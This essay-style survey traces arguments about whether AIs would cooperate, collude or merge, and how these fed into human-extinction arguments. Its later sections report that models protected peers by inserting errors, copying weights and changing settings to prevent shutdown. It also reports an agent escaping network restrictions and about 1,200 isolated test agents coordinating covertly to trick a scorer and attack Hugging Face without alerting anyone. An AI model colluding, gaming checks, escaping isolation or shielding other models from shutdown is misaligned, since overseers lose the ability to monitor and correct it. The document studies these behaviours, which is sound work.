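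Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident outside a simulation. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training, got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. They stopped it from outside, so the incident does not show whether the agent would have obeyed an order to stop.

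## Whether advanced AIs would cooperate with one another

The agent that got around its network restrictions in September 2026 used the opening to contact another AI. In his 1951 radio talk, Turing had said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but he didn't ask why one machine would want to help another.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The machines demand a link, begin with simple arithmetic, and progress to mathematics that no person can follow. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. They then take over the world together.

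In his talk *The Second Superintelligence*, which discusses the film of the novel, Tim Tyler found this collaboration unlikely. He thought that two superintelligences would probably have incompatible goals and that each would try to eclipse the other. He pointed out that companies would merge more if competition law did not stop them, and he doubted that regulators could restrain a superintelligent company. He expected the first superintelligence to spread so quickly that it would face little competition. If two did arise together, he thought an easy victory for one might lead to fewer deaths than a long battle. But even enemies can often do better by making a deal than by fighting, so incompatible goals alone don't settle whether AIs would cooperate.

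### Many AIs as a check on one another

Some writers hoped that a world with many AIs would be safer because the AIs would monitor one another. Others expected rational AIs to settle their differences easily and combine. These views conflict, because AIs that combine easily might do so against the people who rely on them to monitor one another.

Drexler was an early supporter of using AIs to check one another. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he recommended redundancy and independent designs for building trustworthy systems from parts that can fail. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he applied this idea to superintelligent "oracles", which answer questions. The usual objection is that an oracle might deceive people and the oracles checking its answers might collude with it. Drexler replied that such collusion is fragile, and listed conditions that make it easier or harder.

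| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| Collusion works even if some AIs refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories or opposed goals |
| Repeated decisions that every AI can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden |
| All the AIs know these facts about their situation | Each AI lacks much of this knowledge |

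He argued that good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. Several different systems would propose answers, and others would look for faults in them. Each system would start every problem with no memory of the last one and receive only the information it needed.

Suppose 20 critics read a deceptive answer and each has a 90% chance of staying silent about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, that chance is 90%. Extra critics therefore help only if they differ in ways that affect this decision.

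Drexler also considered the fear that superintelligences could work out that others existed and collude without communicating. He answered that they would also work out that some of the others were unlike them, so deception would be risky. This is a good answer if the systems are different, but it is weaker if companies train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Drexler also assumed that developers could control what information each system received.

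### Why rational players might cooperate

Rationality doesn't obviously lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

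Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 that perfectly rational players would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that if the problem has one right answer, all such players will find it, so two of them in the same position will make the same choice. They will either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

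The players don't need to be perfectly alike for his argument to work. Suppose that A thinks there is a probability *s* that B will make the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. Then

cooperating is worth 2*s*

defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*

A can expect to do better by cooperating if *s* is above 3/4. Many game theorists reject this calculation because A's choice does not cause B's. They think A should treat B's choice as already settled, in which case A gains by defecting whatever B chooses. Philosophers still disagree about whether a choice can be rational because of what it indicates about someone else's choice.

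Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all 19 others. A pair got $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got $5 and the other player nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

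Hofstadter's argument applies better to AIs than to his friends. Two copies of a deterministic program will make the same choice if given the same input. But copies in use usually receive different inputs, and developers often add some randomness to a language model's output. Two AIs with different designs may also be no more alike than his friends were.

### Programs that read each other's code

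A program that can read another program's code may not have to guess what the other will do. Economists studied versions of this idea in the 1980s, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee and a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined "program equilibrium" for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

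*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's IsMeBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so they cooperate even though they play only once. But if someone adds a comment to one of the programs, the two are no longer identical and the original defects, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

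*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier approach, developed at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. This can seem circular, since each must first prove that the other will cooperate, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that both can find such a proof.

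1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
2. FairBot cooperates with its copy if it finds a proof of P, so the proof system can establish that if P is provable, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement.
4. The system therefore proves P, each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out this derivation and notes that it assumes a sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements. Under that assumption, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when its opponent will too. A small difference in the code doesn't matter as long as the proof still holds.

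Cooperating with everyone is less safe. Barasz and colleagues also described PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. An AI like this would reward others for being able to withhold cooperation and exploit any that never do.

These results show that selfish programs can cooperate in a single game without an outside authority, but not that they will, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The programs must also show each other the code they will actually run, and have time to find the proofs. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs that can search only proofs of limited length. But nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, even when they can see all its parameters, so FairBot shows that cooperation is possible more than it predicts how today's models would behave.

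### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thought that AIs might merge rather than just cooperate. In *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 list on 16 July, Dai (2008) compared them to companies. Two companies that trade must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble with employees and managers who serve their own interests.

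Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid this trouble by building a third. Its utility function would be a weighted average of theirs:

U(new) = *w* × U(A) + (1 − *w*) × U(B)

Dai suggested that AIs could jointly build a new AI and give it everything they knew and owned. They would only need to verify its goal while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in charge of everything.

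Minds that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share one combined goal, with the help of a trusted third party. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left. His own plan has a similar weakness, because each AI must be sure that the other has handed over everything. An AI that secretly kept a weapons factory could use it after the other had disarmed.

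Less than two months later, Dai (2008) described a deeper problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. In the example, one AI gets a value of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, either through a devastating war or by each converting half the universe.

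Suppose, to add some figures to his example, that a merged AI would have a 98% chance of succeeding at paperclips and a 97% chance of succeeding at staples. If it gives the two goals equal weight, its options are worth

paperclips: 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.490

staples: 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485

a coin toss between them: 0.4875

The merged AI makes paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs might gladly accept the coin toss, which gives each a chance of nearly one half of achieving its goal. But an agent that maximises expected value never prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes. Adjusting the weights can at best make the two goals tie, and the merged AI would then have no reason to toss the coin fairly.

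Two AIs that are rational in the standard sense may therefore refuse to build a third AI that is also rational in that sense, but agree to build one that isn't. Dai thought this meant that people shouldn't expect AIs to follow standard decision theory, which he believed was designed for individuals, not groups.

The AIs could avoid the problem in this example by tossing the coin first and then building an AI with only the winner's goal. That AI could be perfectly rational. But the loser would have to keep a promise that no longer benefited it, so both would need to commit themselves before the toss. The problem would then be enforcing that commitment, and Dai had hoped a merger would make enforcement easier.

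In Dai's other example, two AIs with different beliefs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its combination, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and try neither, since 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 is less than 2. Both AIs would therefore expect to lose by merging. Dai gave them different priors because Aumann's theorem would otherwise rule out such a disagreement once each knew the other's estimate.

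### When both sides expect to win

Disagreement is more dangerous if it concerns the outcome of a war. Suppose that two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 30 of them, and the winner would take the 70 that remained. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth

0.5 × 70 = 35

An equal merger is worth 50 to each, so both should prefer it. But if each believes that it would win 80% of the time, each expects

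0.8 × 70 = 56

Together they would need 112 units to be satisfied, but there are only 100, so no split can satisfy both, even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

If the AIs put their own chances at *p* and *q*, a peaceful split is possible only if

(*p* + *q*) × 70 ≤ 100

The two estimates can therefore total up to about 143%, so the AIs can be somewhat overconfident and still both prefer a deal. A more destructive war would allow more overconfidence. If it would destroy 60 units, even two AIs certain of victory would expect only 40 each, and would do better with an equal split of 50 each.

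AIs might estimate their chances of winning a war better than human governments do, and they could in principle let each other inspect their code and weapons. But each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and an honest inspection could show a rival where to attack. Greater intelligence makes a mistaken war less likely, but it does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

### Hanson's case for trade

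Dai thought trade would be an inefficient substitute for merging. Hanson gave trade and the exchange of ideas a larger role, because he doubted that any AI could advance very far alone. He debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and the posts appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. His team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with early forms of video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

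Hanson argued that Engelbart had missed more than a few key ideas, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If the same is true of AI, a system that kept its improvements to itself would soon fall behind others that shared theirs.

Hanson listed conditions that keep one competitor from getting far ahead of the others. Information leaks let competitors copy the leader, and shared standards help them use what they copy. If companies buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. At the origin of life, one form seems to have eliminated all the others. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less extreme winners, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

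Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list but put most weight on others, above all how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He used this to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He added that Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, whereas AI projects with different values would be less willing to cooperate. He also thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and keep other AIs out of them. But he accepted that competitors would end up less unequal if they could make binding agreements to share their gains.

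Engelbart's failure and Hanson's 1998 figures on hardware are both weak evidence about AIs that do research themselves, because in both cases the designers stayed the same. Much more history supports Hanson's broader claim about innovation. To rebut it, Yudkowsky had to show that a single AI could replace a whole community, not merely that it could improve itself.

### Where this leaves people

Peace among AIs does little to help people if the AIs exclude them from the agreement. By 2001, writers on Friendly AI had cautioned that reciprocity depends on the parties being roughly equal.

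The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose that A and B play it repeatedly, and that if A ever defects, B defects in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, A's choices are worth

always cooperating: 2 / (1 − γ)

defecting from the start: 3 + γ / (1 − γ)

A should cooperate if γ is above 1/2, so an AI that cares enough about the future has a selfish reason to treat B well. But if B cannot retaliate or leave, A gets 3 in every round by defecting, so defecting is always better.

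The example of a war over 100 units has the same weakness. If the stronger AI is certain to win and would destroy only one unit by fighting, it expects to end up with 99 and has no reason to concede more than one. People facing a far stronger machine would be in the weaker side's position, and Shulman's suggestion of trading with AIs depends on the AIs not being confident of victory.

Hanson hoped that law would protect people after they had lost the power to protect themselves. In a passage quoted in Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the country's inhabitants to respect their property. If robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people could live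 comfortably on their savings.

Dai replied that AIs that could merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no shared laws to extend to people. He added that a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, apparently couldn't merge with an AI that did not accept the same control. If merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, corrigibility could put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

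Hanson's hope is doubtful even if AIs never merge, because it depends on the AIs being unable to rob people without weakening the law that protects their own contracts. Human societies have often robbed some people while enforcing contracts among others, for example by enslaving non-citizens. Hanson's argument works best if the AIs differ greatly in power, since a weaker AI might then worry that it would be robbed next.

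### Models that protect other models

Researchers at the University of California recently tested whether models would side with other models against their instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model they evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. Some deliberately put errors in their answers or changed settings to prevent a shutdown. Others pretended to share their users' aims, or copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, elsewhere.

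According to Fortune (2026), the researchers thought that the models might be copying a pattern in human writing, since people protect their loved ones and sometimes strangers. They also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". None of these explanations involves a bargain, whereas Hofstadter's players and Dai's AIs cooperate because they expect to gain by it. A model that copies human loyalty might protect another even if it gained nothing.

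The experiments show that many current models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Palisade's shutdown experiments showed that such results can depend heavily on the wording of a test. The range of models that behaved this way is still a problem for Drexler's proposal, because a developer might choose a critic from a different company to make collusion less likely, but the two companies' models may have picked up the same sympathies from human writing. A critic that predicted its verdict would lead to another model's shutdown could introduce errors to prevent it.

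### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of cooperation arose by accident in July 2026, after OpenAI started a set of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR.

Flaws in the test made some of the tasks impossible. An agent stuck on one of them found a place to leave messages that other agents could see, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

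The agents mostly wanted to trick the automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but thought the scorer would also check the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI's version of the test did not check those records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

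The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The group developed rules for pausing a project or vetoing a risky action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues thought the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributions.

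The agents had trouble cooperating. One announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature. These agents were copies of the same model or closely related models, so AIs with different designs and goals might find coordination much harder than Dai assumed.

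### Why the agents cooperated

Much of the agents' behaviour can be explained without a special theory of cooperation, because even selfish agents would have had good reason to share what they found. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, one agent's success did not reduce another's score, and sharing a discovery usually had little downside. The agents were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma most of the time.

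Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. By its count, 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

The risky experiments are harder to explain by self-interest. Some could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, while other agents got the information. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and sacrificing this chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes and lose 0.05. An agent that cared only about its own score should still refuse and let another agent volunteer.

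Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding in this way, and they found very few explicit trades. The agents gave weight to the group but also considered their own scores. One agent, under pressure to keep a promise to run such an experiment, reasoned, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." But many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway. Another agent weighed the danger to its own task and removed its experiment minutes before submitting.

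The agents seem to have acted more like partners who already shared a goal than like rivals striking a bargain, and they had no need to trade or merge to settle a conflict. The incident therefore gives little support to Dai's prediction that AIs with opposed goals would combine. The published excerpts of the agents' reasoning also show them weighing the benefits to the group, which differs from Hofstadter's argument that similar players will choose alike.

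Shared training probably explains more. The agents had similar or identical networks and similar tasks, and they often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for a newcomer to understand. OpenAI also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that used them got higher scores, training would have reinforced the habit. This explanation is a guess, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

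The agents may have learned to cooperate this way by imitating people. They wrote about teams, owners, vetoes and altruism, and one greeted the board with "We've found other agents!" Human writing is full of people who organise themselves like this. Training could then have strengthened the habit, so imitation and training are compatible explanations. To find out whether rational bargaining can also produce cooperation, researchers would need to observe models with different training and opposed goals, in a situation where each could gain by cheating the other.

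The worst finding for people who hope that AIs will check one another is that no agent alerted people or reported the activity outside the group. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it or took their concerns to the message board instead. A few agents showed restraint. One declined to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But over 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. One of them recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

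The agents met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, since they were similar, shared an aim and could follow one another's decisions for days. They colluded despite their large number, even though a single report to a person might have exposed them. Drexler would have used more varied systems, made some of them critics and limited what each one knew. His scheme also depends on keeping the systems apart, which OpenAI had intended to do with these agents.

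## How the early arguments entered the case for human extinction

Most of the failures described so far could happen without killing everyone, and the early writers usually mentioned extinction as one bad outcome among several. Bostrom treated it as a subject of its own, and in April 2001 he gave a talk on it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The institute's notice *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* announced the written version, which Bostrom described there as a "beefed-up" talk.

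### Bangs and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His references and acknowledgements show where much of the AI material came from. He cited Vinge's 1993 essay, the Extropians' 1998 debate about it and a version of *Creating Friendly AI*. He also thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments.

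He sorted existential disasters by how they end:

- In a bang, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life.
- In a crunch, people survive but never develop into a society of greatly enhanced beings, which he called posthumanity.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

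He ranked his eleven bangs roughly by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example was the Riemann hypothesis story with an unnamed mathematical problem. He explained the disaster as a mistake that turns a subgoal into a supergoal, so the AI pursues a solution for its own sake, while people want it as a means to other things. He referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis.

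The same failure appears again among the shrieks, where a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Bostrom therefore kept the idea of a goal-directed failure but classified it by its result, not by whether the designers chose the wrong goal or the system failed to learn the right one. He did not list incoherent failure, presumably because a machine that merely crashes would rarely end humanity. He dismissed the robot uprising in a note, judging extermination in a conventional war with robots of about human ability extremely unlikely.

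*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition sets the bar unnecessarily high, since it classes even mass suffering as "endurable" if humanity recovers. The definition also affected how people thought about AI, because anyone who looks only for disasters humanity can't recover from will pay little attention to ordinary malfunctions, however many people they hurt.

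Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%. He still wanted superintelligence to be developed early, and he took the same position a year later in the paperclip paper.

### Malignant failures

Twelve years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the early arguments into a case for expecting catastrophe by default. The first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to dominate the world. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't assume it would share human values, and instrumental convergence suggests that it would probably seek resources that people need. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher called the chapter that makes this case the most important in the book, but he expected critics to attack its reasoning.

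Bostrom called a failure malignant if it causes an existential catastrophe. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* gives his three kinds:

- Perverse instantiation means satisfying a goal in a way that goes against the programmers' intentions. An AI that has to make people smile might do it by manipulating their facial muscles.
- Infrastructure profusion means turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the cost of humanity's future. The Riemann and paperclip examples belong here.
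- Mind crime means mistreating computations that matter morally. An AI might simulate human minds to learn psychology and then delete them.

Wiener's story of the monkey's paw is a precursor of the first kind. In 2014, the researcher Katja Grace wrote *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group. In the discussion under the notes, one reader found an early instance of the third kind, mind crime, in the Friendly AI Critical Failure Table, a joke list of disasters that Yudkowsky had posted to SL4 in 2003. Another reader doubted that mind crime belonged with the other two, because it would not stop people from living their lives and could easily happen twice.

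Bostrom classed random malfunction as a benign failure, meaning one that leaves people free to try again, and thought there could be many of these. A malignant failure requires the AI's makers to have got almost everything right, since otherwise the AI would not be capable enough to cause one. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction of many crashes before any subtle disaster, except that Yudkowsky expected programmers to learn from the crashes.

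Grace asked how anyone could tell in advance whether a badly made AI would fail to work or would take over the world. She suggested that it depends on the level at which the error occurs. If a driver types the wrong address into a navigation device, it will guide her competently to the wrong place, but if someone wires the device wrongly, it will probably not work at all.

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 complicates this. Researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. The bug was a low-level error, but it happened to change the model's goal and leave its skill intact. Whether an error affects the goal or the skill seems to matter more than how deep in the program it lies.

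The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quoted, objected that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He pointed out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is roughly the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's objection works against Čapek's robots, but not against the AI that manipulates people's faces, because that AI has no wish to dominate anyone.

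### Failures sorted by cause

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence*, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have helped bring money into the field. Musk and the Future of Life Institute partly funded the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who tried to classify dangerous AIs by when and why they become dangerous. The table below shows the divisions in his *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), with one of his examples in each cell.

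| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Someone builds a robot to kill | Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | People run an AI program received in a signal from space | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the AI's goal | The AI mishears a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the AI's memory | The AI pretends to be benign until it can take over |

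Yampolskiy said the rebellion of a self-aware machine was probably the least likely path and deliberate malice the most dangerous. His scheme mostly doesn't separate misunderstanding an order from having a different goal, since both can count as mistakes.

Roman Yampolskiy suggested that if a single bit were responsible for an AI's friendliness, a cosmic ray could make the AI unfriendly by flipping it. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a random fault would hardly ever produce hostility. Both can be right, because a fault could reverse a goal that the designers had already built even if it could never create a complicated new one. Today's networks have no such single bit, but a sign error at OpenAI had a similar effect when it reversed the reward used to train a language model.

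In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger later sorted AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whether a person, the AI, both, or several competing agents are responsible. They cited early texts, including *Creating Friendly AI*, Shulman's paper on the drives and the joke table from SL4. They distinguished AIs that ignore human values, such as the paperclip maximiser, from AIs that misinterpret them, such as one that covers the universe with smiley faces.

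They also took breakdowns seriously again. If an AI that runs the world suddenly stops, so does everything it controls, including brain implants and defences against other AIs, though its robots might carry on without supervision. A shutdown is therefore harmless only if people don't depend on the system. They imagined that an AI might stop because it decides its goals are arbitrary, much like the AI in Yudkowsky's 1999 scenario, which erases its own reasoning and shuts down. But they considered such a late halt unlikely.

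Turchin and Denkenberger thought other writers had neglected wars between AIs. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and would succeed at even intervals over two years, which would give the leader a head start of only about a week. They doubted that such AIs could reliably make peace by reading each other's code, as FairBot does, because the code could be fake. The guesses are very rough, but they show how much Bostrom's argument depends on how far ahead the leader is.

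The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable behaviour, such as false statements and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AIs act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Grouping incoherent and goal-directed failures together makes sense for governments, which often have to respond before anyone knows why a system misbehaved, but the two may need very different remedies. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio and his colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though those abilities were improving.

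### The argument that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument has roughly these steps, most of which have a recognisable early source.

1. People can build a machine that thinks better than all of humanity, and companies are trying to. Good argued for the possibility in 1959.
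2. Companies grow AIs by training them, and nobody understands the results well enough to choose what they want. This is the newest premise, though Yudkowsky argued with Hibbard in 2006 about what a trained machine would learn.
3. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently. In 2008 Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to behave this way.
4. The AI's goals will differ from those its makers intended, and very few possible goals are best achieved by keeping people alive and free. Yudkowsky used the tank detector to explain the first half of this premise, and he wrote about how small the target is in 2008.
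5. The AI can use the matter and energy that people need to live, and it has reason to stop them from building a rival. The use of people's matter comes from Bostrom's paperclip example of 2003 and Yudkowsky's 2006 draft about atoms.
6. The AI would win any conflict. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, from 1993, and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario support this.
7. People cannot learn from failure, because the first serious one kills them. Bostrom made this point about all existential risks in 2002.
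8. So if anyone builds such a machine with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the fourth premise with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, which was a good source of energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. If the comparison is fair, an AI trained to please people may come to want something as different from a happy person as sucralose is from fruit.

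### Whether it carries over to trained systems

Much of this reasoning dates from when its authors expected programmers to write an AI's goal, and critics doubt that it applies to a system that learns from human examples. Burden and colleagues report an analogy by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in which an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or closed. Only one of the 1,024 arrangements has every window closed, but nobody concludes that aeroplanes will probably fly with a window open, because engineers choose the fully closed arrangement on purpose. A claim about most possible goals is equally weak evidence about the goals that developers will select.

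Engineers cannot yet see a trained network's aims. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because companies build "black boxes" whose workings nobody can inspect, which he thinks makes alignment nearly impossible. In his view, the change from designed to trained systems makes the old problem harder, because developers can no longer write down a goal and correct it later if it is wrong.

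In a short review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill found the comparison with evolution weak. He argued that developers can watch an AI's behaviour and change its training, whereas no one planned ahead or checked what people were coming to want as natural selection shaped them. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares treated any misalignment as catastrophic, when an AI with slightly wrong goals might still dislike risk enough to prefer a deal with people to a war.

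Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can check how an AI behaves. Checking helps least with an AI that behaves well because it knows somebody is checking, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares give so little weight to good behaviour so far. Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress who can play any number of drunks without being drunk. The comparison shows that imitating kindness doesn't require being kind. But the actress also has human values, so the comparison doesn't show that a model trained on human writing will lack kindness.

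Burden and colleagues describe another of Garfinkel's objections, that understanding what people want is part of being capable. This resembles Hibbard's argument about smiling faces, and the same reply applies, that an AI can understand what people want without adopting it as a goal.

The premise about persistent goals has a better defence than the early texts gave it. According to Burden and colleagues, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs with their own goals will be more useful for tasks such as trading shares than AIs that only answer questions. Companies would then have reason to build AIs with goals even if intelligence could exist without them. Companies now give their models long tasks, which is consistent with this argument.

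Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), that the new book barely defends the sudden intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky's older case relied on. If AIs improve gradually, she argued, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face one that could kill them. A study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, which Burden and colleagues cite, gives her argument some support because it found that sudden jumps were rare.

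Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. However slowly AIs improve, he argued, there must be a first one that could defeat humanity, and every method for controlling it will have come from tests on AIs that could not. He is right that this difference remains, but its importance depends on how closely the last weak AI resembles the first dangerous one. If progress is gradual, they might be very similar.

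The most careful estimate that Burden and colleagues knew of gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. It comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), who multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

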